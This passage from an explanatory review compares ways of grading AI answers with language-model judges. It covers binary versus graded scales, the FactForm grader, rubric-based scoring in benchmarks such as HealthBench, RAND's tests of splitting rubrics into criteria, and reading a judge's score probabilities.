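The two findings are compatible because the average difference between runs depends on the size of the changes as well as their frequency. When a graded judge changes its grade for a partly correct answer, it might move from 0.5 to 0.75, while a binary judge has to move between 0 and 1. A graded judge can therefore change its grade more often than a binary judge and still have a similar average difference.

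Feng and colleagues built a grader called FactForm based on this observation. The judge fills in a form with a fixed set of options, and a program converts its choices into the main part of the score, giving similar scores to descriptions that judges easily confuse. Before grading, a separate step searches Wikipedia using only the question and writes a short factual note. The judge then decides whether the answer commits to anything, how it compares with the references and, if it doesn't match them, whether the note supports it.

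| What the judge selects on the form | Score |
|---|---|
| No real answer | 0 |
| Several candidate answers, with no choice between them | 0.25 |
| Matches a reference | 1 |
| No match, but the note supports the answer | 1 |
| No match, and the note contradicts the answer | 0 |
| Less precise than the references, note silent | 0.85 |
| Only some of the requested items, note silent | 0.6 |
| Different from the references, note silent, judge believes it correct / is unsure / believes it incorrect | 0.75 / 0.5 / 0 |

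If the answer contains a false statement about what the question asks for, the program multiplies the score by 0.25. The judge also estimates the probability that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer, and this estimate makes up 10% of the final score. Suppose the note doesn't mention the 1993 prize. The Hulse answer gets 0.6 from the form because it names only one laureate. If the judge estimates a 0.3 probability of acceptance, the final score is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.57.

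On the 998 answers, FactForm had a balanced error of 0.077, an AUROC of 0.985 and an average difference between runs of 0.014, better than all three ordinary judges on each measure. But it changes much more than the scale, adding outside facts and a detailed procedure. Its balanced error without the facts was 0.087, so the form accounts for much of the gain.

Feng and colleagues tested two variants that bear more directly on the choice of scale. With the form's score alone, AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.949, because the form produces few distinct values and leaves many ties. With the probability alone, AUROC was 0.987, but the difference between runs rose to 0.021. Here the finer scale ranked answers better but gave less consistent results between runs, and adding a small amount of it to the form's score was enough to break the ties.

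The exact values in the table matter little. Feng and colleagues tried 729 combinations of alternative values, and balanced error stayed between 0.073 and 0.081. The choice of judge model matters more. Between DeepSeek and GPT-6.1 Terra, FactForm's scores differed by 0.033 on average, and the five-point judge's by 0.021. With Terra as the judge, FactForm no longer had a lower balanced error than the simple judges. The form also costs about four times as much per answer. When the references are complete and current, it is hard to improve on a plain binary comparison with them.

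### What changing the numeric range does

Li and colleagues tested three numeric scales, 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Twelve graduate students graded 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on all three scales. Sessions with different scales were about a week or more apart, so that the students would be less likely to remember their earlier grades. Six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the much smaller Mistral 7B, graded the same items on the same scales. The table gives the intraclass correlation between the average human grade and the average model grade.

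| Items | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Similarity of two sentences (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxicity of a text (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Responses to moral dilemmas (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Summaries of news articles (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness of answers (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
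| Answers to open-ended requests (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The kind of task affects agreement far more than the range of the scale does. Agreement on sentence similarity is above 0.87 on every scale, while agreement on summaries never reaches 0.6. The 0-to-5 scale did best on four of the six benchmarks. The 0-to-10 scale did worst on five but best on the sixth, MT-Bench, so neither scale's results should be treated as a general rule. Each benchmark figure is also based on only 25 items.

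The human graders seem to account for some of the weakness of the 0-to-10 scale. The six male students agreed with one another less on 0 to 10 than on 0 to 5 (0.836 against 0.904), while the six female students were equally consistent on both. The models agreed with one another slightly more on 0 to 10 than on either of the other scales. Because the human grades changed with the scale, lower agreement between models and people does not by itself mean that the models graded worse.

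The gap between the 0-to-5 and 0-to-100 scales is small enough to be due to chance. Li and colleagues repeated part of the test with Gemini and Llama at four settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. They describe the ranking of the scales as relatively stable, but Gemini's agreement with people on the 0-to-100 scale ranged from 0.704 to 0.784. That range is six times as large as the overall difference between the two scales.

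Because every scale allowed fractions, this experiment varied only the range of numbers and any tendencies the models have when scoring on a given range. It had no yes-or-no condition, so it doesn't show that graded scoring beats yes-or-no scoring. Thinking mode was off, which makes the results relevant to judges that may not reason first, but only for the choice among numeric ranges.

In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues used the full benchmarks to test whether a model gives the same item equivalent grades on different scales. Averaged over the six models, the intraclass correlation across the three scales was about 0.95 for toxicity but 0.74 for open-ended requests, where Mistral's was only 0.48. Some of this disagreement is ordinary variation between runs, since the judges ran at temperature 1. Even so, an evaluator can't safely convert a score of 7 out of 10 from one study into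 3.5 out of 5 for comparison with another.

A newer study instead found smaller errors on finer scales. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models rate the sentiment of 501 sentences and the toxicity of 521. The models used whole-number scales of 1 to 7, −3 to 3 and 0 to 100, and a decimal scale of 0 to 1. Between 10 and 15 people had rated each sentence from 1 to 7, so the researchers converted all the models' ratings to that range. The typical error per sentence was 0.44 points on the two finer scales (0 to 100 and 0 to 1) and 0.55 on the two coarser ones.

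Rounding probably explains a good part of that difference. The average of ten or more human ratings is usually not a whole number, so a judge restricted to whole numbers cannot match it. If the errors on the finer scales roughly follow a bell curve, rounding the scores to whole points would by itself raise the typical error from 0.44 to about 0.50.

The scale's labels had the largest effect in the study. Changing only the scale could shift a judge's average toxicity rating by as much as 0.93 points, nearly a sixth of the range. Most of this came from the −3 to 3 scale, on which models rated texts as more toxic than people did. Without that scale, toxicity ratings shifted by only 0.07 points on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the models treated 0 as "neutral" rather than as the middle of the range. Longer prompts that explained the levels reduced the problem.

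The choice of scale can also change which model looks like the best judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked among the top three at rating sentiment on the seven-point scales, but between eighth and tenth on the 0-to-100 scale. The study also included a yes-or-no task, but it used different items, so the results can't be used to compare binary with graded scoring.

### Yes-or-no and graded judgements of search results

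Some studies of search engines do include a yes-or-no scale in their comparisons. In these studies, the judge receives a query and a passage and decides how relevant the passage is. This resembles grading an answer to a question, although a passage may be relevant without fully answering the query.

Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) used GPT-4o to grade the same passages by several methods in *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, a paper presented at the SIGIR conference on information retrieval. Their data included three years of TREC, a long-running set of search evaluations in which human assessors grade passages from 0 to 3. For each query, they called the passages with the highest human grade "best" and those with a lower grade above 0 "acceptable". When they paired a best passage with an acceptable one for the same query, the binary judge gave both the same verdict in 77% of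 pairs, as one would expect if both kinds of passage are relevant enough to earn a yes.

Losing those distinctions did surprisingly little harm to the ranking of whole search systems. For each year's evaluation, Arabzadeh and Clarke ranked the entered systems by the judge's grades and used Kendall's tau to compare that ranking with the official one, which was based on human grades. Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

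| Grading method | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no for the whole passage | 0.869 | 0.922 | 0.904 |
| 0 to 3 for the whole passage | 0.920 | 0.894 | 0.890 |
| Yes or no on ten sub-questions, averaged | 0.794 | 0.881 | 0.711 |
| 1 to 5 on ten sub-questions, averaged | 0.863 | 0.890 | 0.832 |

For whole passages, the graded judge did better in 2019 and the binary judge did better in the other two years, and their averages are nearly the same (0.901 and 0.898). A system's position depends on many passages, so the differences lost in individual verdicts can even out. However, the binary and graded prompts came from different research groups, and either may be better worded.

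The last two rows come closer to changing only the scale. A model first broke each query into ten sub-questions. The judge then assessed how well a passage answered each one, using either yes or no or a grade from 1 to 5, and a program averaged the results. The graded version agreed better with the official ranking in all three years, by a wide margin in 2021. So grading each sub-question can still improve agreement, even though ten yes-or-no verdicts already combine into a fairly fine-grained score.

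Arabzadeh and Clarke also scored one set of outputs in two ways, which removes any effect of the prompt. The judge had recorded whether a passage supported, partly supported or did not support each fact in a list. Giving half credit for partial support, instead of none, barely changed tau in 2019 (from 0.857 to 0.863), raised it in 2020 (from 0.791 to 0.866) and lowered it in 2021 (from 0.810 to 0.769).

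*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) compares binary and graded relevance labels on the 2019 and 2020 TREC data and finds that the binary labels agree better with human labels, as measured by Cohen's kappa. This does not by itself show that yes-or-no grading is better, because kappa in its basic form counts a near miss as a full disagreement, and only a graded judge can make near misses. A graded judge can therefore have the lower kappa and still order the passages better.

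The same paper includes a fairer comparison, in which the researchers converted the graded labels to yes or no after the judge had assigned them. The converted labels overrated passages less often than the verdicts of a judge that had to answer yes or no directly. This stricter result is not necessarily more accurate, because the fixed cutoff may just be higher than the one the judge implicitly uses for "relevant".

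### How many levels judges really use

A ten-point scale is useful only if the judge's scores distinguish between different levels of quality. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites a test on ELITR-Bench, a benchmark of questions about meetings, in which GPT-4 graded answers from 1 to 10. Compared with human grades, its scores formed three groups: 1 to 2, 3 to 5, and 6 to 10. An answer with a 9 was not reliably better than one with a 6, so a pass mark of 8 would have been close to arbitrary. For this reason, the paper uses a scale of 0, 1 and 2.

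Scores can also bunch at the top. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested judges on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, using scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10 and no reference answers. The preferred responses nearly always scored high, often above 8 out of 10, but the rejected ones scored only slightly lower, and ties were frequent. Scores also changed from one run to the next.

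Both findings are evidence against long scales, but neither supports choosing a yes-or-no scale over a three-level one. If a judge can reliably separate three groups, a yes-or-no scale merges two of them.

*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests judges that grade how AI agents use software tools. The judges could return 0, 0.5 or 1. When the researchers converted the results to binary, the new ranking of judges had almost no relation to the old one, with a rank correlation of 0.03. They conclude that the middle score carries information and recommend keeping it, though the argument is weaker than it first appears.

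The conversion itself caused much of the change. It counted every 0.5 as agreeing with the correct verdict, whatever that was, so judges that often returned 0.5 got credit without choosing a verdict. GPT-5.4 returned 0.5 in 28% of cases and gained 12 percentage points. A judge that had to choose between yes and no would have got some of those cases wrong. The result is a reason not to convert middle grades this way, but it doesn't show how the same judges would perform with a binary prompt.

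### The engineering case for pass/fail

Engineers who build AI products often recommend pass/fail grading over scores from 1 to 5. One prominent source of this advice is *AI Evals*, the consultant Hamel Husain's collection of questions and answers. In *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings*, Husain argues that the difference between neighbouring grades, such as 3 and 4, is subjective, and that different annotators apply it differently. People also tend to pick middle grades to avoid hard decisions, according to Husain, while a binary choice forces them to decide and makes errors quicker to analyse. Husain suggests tracking gradual progress with several separate pass/fail checks.

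Most of these reasons concern people. They apply well to a team that has to agree on what counts as a failure before it can fix anything. Such a team can discuss a rule like "an answer that omits a laureate fails" more easily than the difference between a 3 and a 4. The reasons apply less well to language models, which don't get tired of hard decisions and whose scores in the reference-free test bunched near the top of the scale rather than the middle.

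Husain also argues that graded ratings need larger samples to detect a difference. The standard calculation shows that they need smaller ones if both scales measure equally well. Husain's claim can still hold if graded ratings are much noisier, or if nearly all of them fall on one or two points. That depends on how badly people or models use the scale, which a team can check on a sample of its own answers before giving up the finer grades.

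Willison (2024), in *30th October 2024*, summarises an earlier guide in which Husain recommends asking a domain expert whether the AI achieved the desired outcome. The expert answers yes or no and writes a critique explaining the answer, which preserves nuance that the verdict leaves out. Adopting the yes-or-no verdict but forbidding the explanation follows only half of this recommendation.

Instacart, the grocery delivery company, reports a similar preference. Wu's *Turbocharging Customer Support Chatbot Development with LLM-Based Automated Evaluation* describes a system that checks customer-service chats against a list of true-or-false criteria and adds up the results. The post states that binary scoring was more consistent than a 1-to-10 scale, matched human judgement more closely and needed less work on the prompts. It gives no figures for the comparison, so readers can't tell how large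 the advantage was or whether the 1-to-10 prompt had comparable instructions. Instacart's judges also write a rationale for their verdicts, and the total for each chat is a graded score.

Arize, which makes evaluation software, explains its reasons in more detail in a post that Jolley co-wrote. The company added spelling errors to a passage and asked ChatGPT, Claude and Mixtral to score it from 0 to 10 according to the percentage of misspelled words. The scores varied between models, between prompts and sometimes between runs, and the company concluded that these models do not handle continuous ranges well enough for numeric grading. But the models are now old, and estimating the percentage of misspellings is a different skill from judging whether an answer is right.

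In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, a guide for developers, Arize makes the broader claim that binary outputs tend to be more stable than numeric scores, based on the company's experience. Arize is more careful in *evaluation types*, a page of its product documentation. There it recommends categories over numeric scores, but allows more than two categories and acknowledges that a binary result cannot capture nuanced judgements. This supports named levels such as "correct", "partly correct" and "incorrect" as much as it supports pass/fail.

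The published comparisons support only part of the engineering case. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, the binary judge was about as accurate as the graded ones and accepted fewer wrong answers, so it suits a team that wants a simple, cautious check. But it was not clearly more consistent, and it ranked answers less well. In the TREC comparison, binary verdicts on whole passages ranked systems about as well as grades did, but could not separate most of the best passages from merely acceptable ones. A team that must tell partly correct answers from complete ones therefore needs a scale with at least three levels.

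## How graders in use treat partly correct answers

Benchmarks with open-ended questions grade partly correct answers in three main ways. Some give one verdict on the whole answer, some add a middle category worth half a mark, and others check many yes-or-no criteria and add up the results. The answer "Russell Hulse, for discovering a pulsar" could get no marks, half marks or two-thirds of the marks, depending on the design. The designs also differ in whether the judge may write out its reasoning.

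### One verdict for the whole answer

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test of expert-level questions in many disciplines, uses a binary judge with a reason-first prompt. The judge copies out the final answer from the system's response, explains whether it differs meaningfully from the reference answer, and then writes "yes" or "no". The judge must not solve the problem itself. It can accept a small margin of error in numbers, but must write "no" for any inconsistency or ambiguity. The Hulse answer would fail because it is not equivalent to a reference that names both laureates.

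This rule suits a benchmark whose questions have short, unambiguous answers. It gives no credit for good work that ends in a wrong answer, so a response with nine correct steps and an error in the tenth scores the same as a wrong guess. Copying out the final answer also prevents a long response from losing marks merely for containing more than the reference does.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Karina and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions. The prompt tells the judge to reply with only a single letter, which stands for "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". A correct answer must contain all the important information in the reference and contradict none of it.

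One of the prompt's worked examples deals with incomplete answers. The question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, and the reference answer is Malia and Sasha. "Malia" alone counts as incorrect, but an answer that names Malia and expresses uncertainty about the other child counts as not attempted. By the same logic, "Russell Hulse, for discovering a pulsar" would be incorrect, while "Russell Hulse, but I don't remember who shared it with him" would be not attempted.

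"Not attempted" therefore reflects whether an answer acknowledges a gap, not how much of the answer is correct. Suppose a system answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 40 incorrectly, and on the other 20 it gives half the answer and notes that the rest is missing. It scores 40% overall and 50% on the questions counted as attempted. Without those notes, both scores would be 40%, even though the answers would contain the same correct information.

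SimpleQA's prompt also instructs the judge to require only what the question asks for, even when the reference contains more. For the question "Name a winner of the 1993 Nobel Prize in Physics", "Russell Hulse" would be correct even if the reference listed both laureates. Without such a rule, a judge may treat every difference from the reference as an omission.

### A binary judge checked against people

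The grading instruction is looser in *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on South Korean fire-safety law. It collects 876 questions that the public sent to the National Fire Agency, along with the agency's official answers. GPT-4o graded the models' answers and was not allowed to explain its grades. It had to return 1 if an answer was factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive" relative to the official one, and 0 otherwise.

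Two of the researchers then graded GPT-4o's answers to the questions, consulting the official answers and the relevant legal texts. The table compares their grades with the judge's.

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge agreed with people on 88.3% of answers, but nearly all of its errors were wrongful rejections. It rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted, and accepted about 3% of those that people rejected. People accepted 72.0% of the answers and the judge accepted 62.1%, so the benchmark would score this system about ten percentage points lower than people did. More than a quarter of the answers the judge rejected were ones that people had accepted. Kappa works out to about 0.74 between the judge and people, compared with 0.88 between the two people.

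The reasons for the strictness are less clear. Chae and colleagues write that the judge may reject an answer that is consistent with the facts but underspecified, even though a person would accept it. But in the individual cases they examined, they report that wrong rejections occurred mostly when the official answer was brief and the model's answer was more detailed.

Their example of a wrong rejection fits both descriptions. Someone asked whether a vehicle ramp open to the outside air has any places that don't need fire detectors. The agency replied that the ramp might be exempt as a place where outside air flows in, such as a barn, and advised asking the local fire station. The model listed eight kinds of exempt place, including that one. It gave more information than the agency but didn't say which exemption might apply to the ramp, and it left out the advice to ask the fire station.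 The human graders accepted the list as correct and useful.

Because the prompt asked only for a verdict, the researchers could only guess why the judge returned 0, writing that it "likely" penalized the list for omitting the advice. They also give conflicting explanations for an answer the judge wrongly accepted. The question was when a military building without a recorded approval date needs its first inspection. The agency referred the person to the Ministry of National Defense, while the model suggested the fire authorities. The researchers write in one passage that the judge was too generous about the missing ministry, and in another that it put too much weight on the omission, which would explain a rejection but not an acceptance. A written reason might have helped to settle both cases, although a judge's explanation does not always accurately describe how it reached the grade.

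If the judge penalizes answers for containing more detail than the reference, it will underrate thorough models more than brief ones, which could change their ranking. A rule like SimpleQA's could reduce the problem by specifying which omissions matter and that correct extra detail doesn't count against an answer.

### A middle category

Half marks are the simplest alternative to all-or-nothing grading. Thomas, Shum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance*, tested models on the rules for shipping dangerous goods by sea. The judge graded answers to 360 open-ended questions as correct (1), partial (0.5) or incorrect (0). When a question had several correct answers, the response had to list them all for full credit, and a partial list earned partial credit. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking mode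 off. The paper does not state whether the prompt asked for written reasons.

The Hulse answer would presumably get 0.5. So would almost any other answer between fully right and fully wrong, and this makes the middle category coarse. The same benchmark uses a finer rule for questions that a program can grade:

score = correct items given / the larger of (items required, items given)

If a question has four correct answers, this formula awards 0.75 to a system that gives three of them and 0.25 to a system that gives only one. The three-way judge would give 0.5 in both cases. The formula also penalizes guessing, because a system that names Hulse and three people who had nothing to do with the prize gets 0.25 instead of the 0.5 it would get for naming Hulse alone. A judge with a middle category can take wrong additions into account only if its prompt explains how.

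Half marks also make the average harder to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score on the open-ended questions, 86.5%. Leaving aside topic weighting, that score could mean that 86.5% of the answers were fully correct and the rest wrong, or that 73% were fully correct and 27% partly correct. Similarly, the two systems that name Jupiter's moons would tie at 50%, though one always names three of the four and the other names all four half the time and none otherwise.

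Thomas and colleagues point out that in real operations with dangerous goods, anything short of full accuracy is a regulatory failure. An answer that gives the right hazard class but omits the rule to keep two substances apart may earn half a mark, even though the omission could cause a fire.

The human check in this benchmark doesn't directly test the 0.5 grade, because it used a different task from sorting answers into three classes. The judge rated 90 answers from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as factual accuracy and clarity, and wrote a justification for each rating. Two experts reviewed 100 of the 450 ratings and broadly agreed with 74% and 71% of them. The experts saw the judge's rating before giving their opinion, which tends to raise agreement. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading written legal answers, cites research in which second graders agreed more with a first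 grade when they could see it.

### Many small verdicts added up

Criteria-based grading replaces one difficult judgement with several easier ones. In *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of health conversations, physicians wrote a separate set of criteria for each of 5,000 conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with positive points for things a good response should contain and negative points for things it should avoid, such as dangerous advice. The judge looks at one criterion at a time, writes an explanation, and then returns "true" or "false". A program adds the points for the criteria the response meets and divides the sum by the total of the positive points.

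With the three criteria for the Nobel question weighted equally, the Hulse answer scores 2/3 because it doesn't name Taylor. The evaluator can also see which part is missing, which a graded judge's 0.67 alone would not show.

The total depends heavily on how someone writes and weights the criteria. The table grades the same answer with six different rubrics.

| Criteria | Points earned | Score |
|---|---|---|
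| Names Hulse (1), names Taylor (1), identifies a pulsar (1) | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| The same, with 2 points for each name | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| The same, with 1 point for each name and 4 for the pulsar | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| Three equal criteria, plus "names both laureates" (1) | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Three equal criteria, plus "gives a reason for the prize" (1) | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| "Names both laureates" (1), identifies a pulsar (1) | 1 of 2 | 50% |

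The second and third rubrics change only the weights, which reflect how much the evaluator cares about each part. The fourth and fifth contain overlapping criteria. "Names both laureates" penalizes the answer a second time for omitting Taylor, and "gives a reason for the prize" credits it a second time for mentioning the pulsar. Such overlap changes the weights unintentionally and is easy to miss in a long rubric.

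The last rubric combines two requirements in one criterion. HealthBench's prompt instructs the judge to return "true" only if the response meets every part of a criterion, with an exception for lists of examples introduced by words such as "for example". The Hulse answer therefore gets no credit for naming Hulse. Splitting an answer into criteria allows partial credit across the criteria but not within each one.

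When every criterion is worth the same positive number of points, a false statement also loses no more than an omission. "Joseph Taylor and Russell Hulse, for discovering a new type of quasar" meets two of the three original criteria and scores 67%, the same as the answer without Taylor. Adding a fourth criterion worth −1 for a false claim about the discovery would lower the quasar answer to 33% and leave the other at 67%. HealthBench uses negative points for this purpose.

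Adding up points works less well when one part of an answer depends on another. Nagl gives an example from law exams in which question A, worth four points, decides whether question B, worth six, arises. A student who answers A with a defensible "no" has no reason to discuss B. Dividing that student's points by ten would punish a valid solution, but dividing by four would give a shorter answer full marks. Examiners need an explicit rule for such cases. They also need one for errors that follow from an earlier error, because German examination law forbids counting the same mistake twice.

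Some errors should outweigh everything an answer gets right. Nagl cites a Polish study in which a language-model judge graded three model-written judgments from a public procurement exam. The judge had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, yet gave all three between 85 and 90 points out of 100. The official committee had given them between 8 and 37 points and failed them for fundamental errors. A rubric can handle such errors with a large negative score or a rule that caps the total, but only if its author anticipates them.

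The next table compares the five graders. The last column applies each rule to "Russell Hulse, for discovering a pulsar".

| Grader | Possible results | Written reasoning | Probable grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Yes or no | Required before the verdict | No |
| SimpleQA | Correct, incorrect or not attempted | Forbidden | Incorrect |
| Fire-safety law | 1 or 0 | Forbidden | 0 |
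| Maritime dangerous goods | 1, 0.5 or 0 | Not stated; thinking mode off | 0.5 |
| HealthBench | True or false for each criterion, then a weighted total | Required before each verdict | 67% with three equal criteria |

Language-model judges can agree well with people on single criteria. Nagl reports that on 34 HealthBench criteria that several physicians had agreed on, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians at a rate within the range of the physicians' agreement with one another. In a benchmark of US legal research, judges from three providers reached a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73 with the majority verdict of three attorneys, while the attorneys reached 0.64 with one another. The second comparison favors the judges, because a majority verdict is less erratic than one attorney's. Neither result shows that an answer's total score is right, since the weights could be poor or the rubric could leave out something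 important.

### Does splitting improve the grades?

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) argues for splitting a broad quality, such as the coherence of a summary, into narrower aspects and asking the judge yes-or-no questions about each. The score is the share of "yes" answers. Across 12 judge models, these scores correlated strongly with human ratings, and average agreement between the models was 0.45 higher than with ordinary rating scales, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

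Google researchers found a similar benefit for health answers. In *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models* (2025), Mallinar, Heydari and colleagues replaced rating scales with "precise Boolean rubrics", long lists of specific yes-or-no questions. Long lists take time to fill in, so in an adaptive version a language model first selects the questions relevant to the answer. Experts, non-experts and automated judges all agreed more when using the adaptive rubrics than when using rating scales, and human graders needed about half as much time.

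Both studies emphasize agreement between graders, but graders can agree and still be wrong. Nagl's review finds that yes-or-no criteria produce better agreement with people than finer labels do, but partly because coarse labels discard information. For example, two graders who would give a paragraph 3 and 4 out of 5 agree perfectly if both mark it "acceptable". The review also finds that splitting criteria into ever smaller items does not always help.

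The strongest evidence against splitting comes from the research organization RAND. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested five methods with five models, none of which reasons before replying:

- **Single rubric.** The judge reads the whole rubric, with a description of every possible score, and grades the answer in one step.
- **List of items.** The judge checks each required item in a separate call and returns 0 or 1, and a program adds up the results.
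- **Criteria decomposition.** OpenAI's o4-mini turns the rubric into criteria and subcriteria. A program then chooses the weights that give the smallest error on 85 artificial examples.
- **Metaprompting.** A model rewrites the rubric in more detail, adding a role for the judge, decision procedures and examples.
- **Prompt optimization.** A program called DSPy searches for wording that reduces the error on artificial examples.

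The answers came from four benchmarks with expert grades: 235 school essays graded from 1 to 6, 596 responses to harmful requests graded from 0 to 3, 48 long answers about biology, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA, graded from 0 to 6. The researchers measured the average distance between the judge's grade and the experts' grade as a fraction of the scale's range, so an error of 0.10 on the essays is half a point.

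They used criteria decomposition for the essays and harmful requests, and the list of items for the biology answers and DNA orders. The averages in the next table cover all five models.

| Answers | Source of the separate criteria | Error with a single rubric | Error with separate criteria | Models that did better with separate criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | Written by o4-mini | 0.129 | 0.156 | 0 of 5 |
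| Responses to harmful requests | Written by o4-mini | 0.119 | 0.257 | 0 of 5 |
| Biology answers | Written by experts | 0.168 | 0.146 | 3 of 5 |
| DNA orders | Written by experts | 0.058 | 0.092 | 0 of 5 |

The single rubric had the smaller error in 17 of 20 comparisons. Metaprompting and prompt optimization were no improvement overall. On the harmful requests, metaprompting had errors of 0.44 to 0.52, compared with 0.10 to 0.15 for the single rubric, so a more detailed prompt can be much worse. Prompt optimization more than doubled the error on essays for three of the five models. Dev and colleagues suspect that it adapted too closely to the artificial examples.

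The single rubric's advantage over splitting is about three percentage points on essays and DNA orders and 14 on harmful requests, but there is none on biology answers. The report's headline result, that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 points, compares these models with weaker ones, GPT-4.1 nano and the older grading model Prometheus, which also used a single rubric, so much of that gain comes from better models.

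The biology results also show which judges benefit from splitting.

| Judge | Single rubric | Item by item |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 |

The three judges that did worst with the single rubric improved, while the two best got slightly worse. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle to keep track of many requirements at once, and these questions have up to 22. With only 48 answers, most of the differences could be due to chance, but Haiku's is large enough that it probably isn't.

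Checking items separately also narrowed the range of the judges' errors, from 0.120–0.263 with the single rubric to 0.136–0.155 with the list. This agrees with CheckEval's main finding that checklists bring different judge models closer together. That finding is compatible with RAND's conclusion, because splitting the rubric can make a group of judges more uniform while making the best one less accurate.

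The studies also differ in what they compare. CheckEval and the Google study replaced broad rating scales with specific questions, so their graders received more guidance as well as a new format. In the list-of-items test, RAND's single rubric already contained the full expert instructions, so splitting them gave the judge no new information. A checklist may help largely because it spells out what a good answer contains, which a single prompt can also do.

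Evidence from law supports this explanation. Nagl reviews a study of German law exams in which GPT-5 agreed more with human graders when it had both a sample solution and a grading scheme. Agreement rose from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law, on a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement. On four US law-school exams, GPT-5 followed the professor's grades closely when it had the professor's rubric, but scoring each element of the rubric separately did not improve the match.

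Who wrote the criteria also matters. Experts wrote the biology items, while o4-mini wrote the criteria for the essays and harmful requests. A program then set the weights of the o4-mini criteria using artificial examples. Nagl finds that generated rubrics are generally worse than expert-written ones. RAND's poor results for criteria decomposition are therefore evidence against automatically generated criteria, and weaker evidence against a rubric like HealthBench's.

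How people graded the answers also affects which method matches their grades better. Experts graded the biology answers against lists of required items, so adding up items resembles what they did. The essay graders gave one overall score, which need not equal any weighted sum of parts. For the harmful requests, three people each voted 0 or 1 on whether the model had complied, and the researchers added the votes. If all three voted 0 because the model refused, the right score is 0, but a judge that finds three of nine subcriteria satisfied would still award a third of the marks. Adding up criteria can therefore give unintended partial credit where people see a yes-or-no distinction.

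The DNA orders don't fit this pattern. Experts wrote that rubric too, yet every model did worse when it checked the items separately. The records being graded can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and whether an agent completed one step may depend on what happened in another. A judge that checks one item at a time may miss this connection, which a judge that sees the whole rubric can take into account. RAND did not test this explanation.

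Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default. For small models or long lists of requirements, they suggest trying separate items and comparing the results with those from the single rubric. For evaluators who need only an accurate total, that advice fits the evidence. Those who need to know what an answer left out have a reason to use separate items even if the total is slightly less accurate, because a single grade of 4 out of 6 doesn't show which part is missing.

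## What the judge's score probabilities show with and without reasoning

A printed grade also doesn't show how close the judge came to giving a different one. An evaluator who can see the judge's probability for each possible score can turn these probabilities into a grade in two ways. Top-token reading takes the most probable score, which is also what the judge prints when the developer turns off random sampling. Mean reading multiplies each score by its probability and adds up the results.

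Suppose a judge with a verdict-only prompt grades two answers to the Nobel question from 0 to 5. The first is "Russell Hulse, for discovering a pulsar". The second is "Russell Hulse and his PhD supervisor, for discovering a new type of pulsar", which points to Taylor without naming him. The judge might assign these probabilities:

| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Top token | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
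| Hulse only | 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 | 2.85 |
| Hulse and his supervisor | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 3 | 3.60 |

The first answer's mean score is (1 × 0.05) + (2 × 0.30) + (3 × 0.45) + (4 × 0.15) + (5 × 0.05) = 2.85. The two answers tie under top-token reading, since both get a 3. The second answer ranks higher under mean reading because its next most likely score was a 4, while the first answer's was a 2.

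Mean reading works on a binary judge too. If "no" counts as 0 and "yes" as 1, the mean is simply the probability of "yes", so a yes-or-no prompt can produce a continuous score. The model usually puts a little probability on other tokens as well, so evaluators divide by the total for the two permitted words:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), a paper on AI agents that carry out long tasks, uses this score. Its prompt allows the judge only one token, "Yes" or "No", with no explanation.

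The mean still discards how the judge's probability is spread across the scores. A judge that splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5 has the same mean as one that puts it all on 3. Averaging also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5.

### From G-Eval to newer tests

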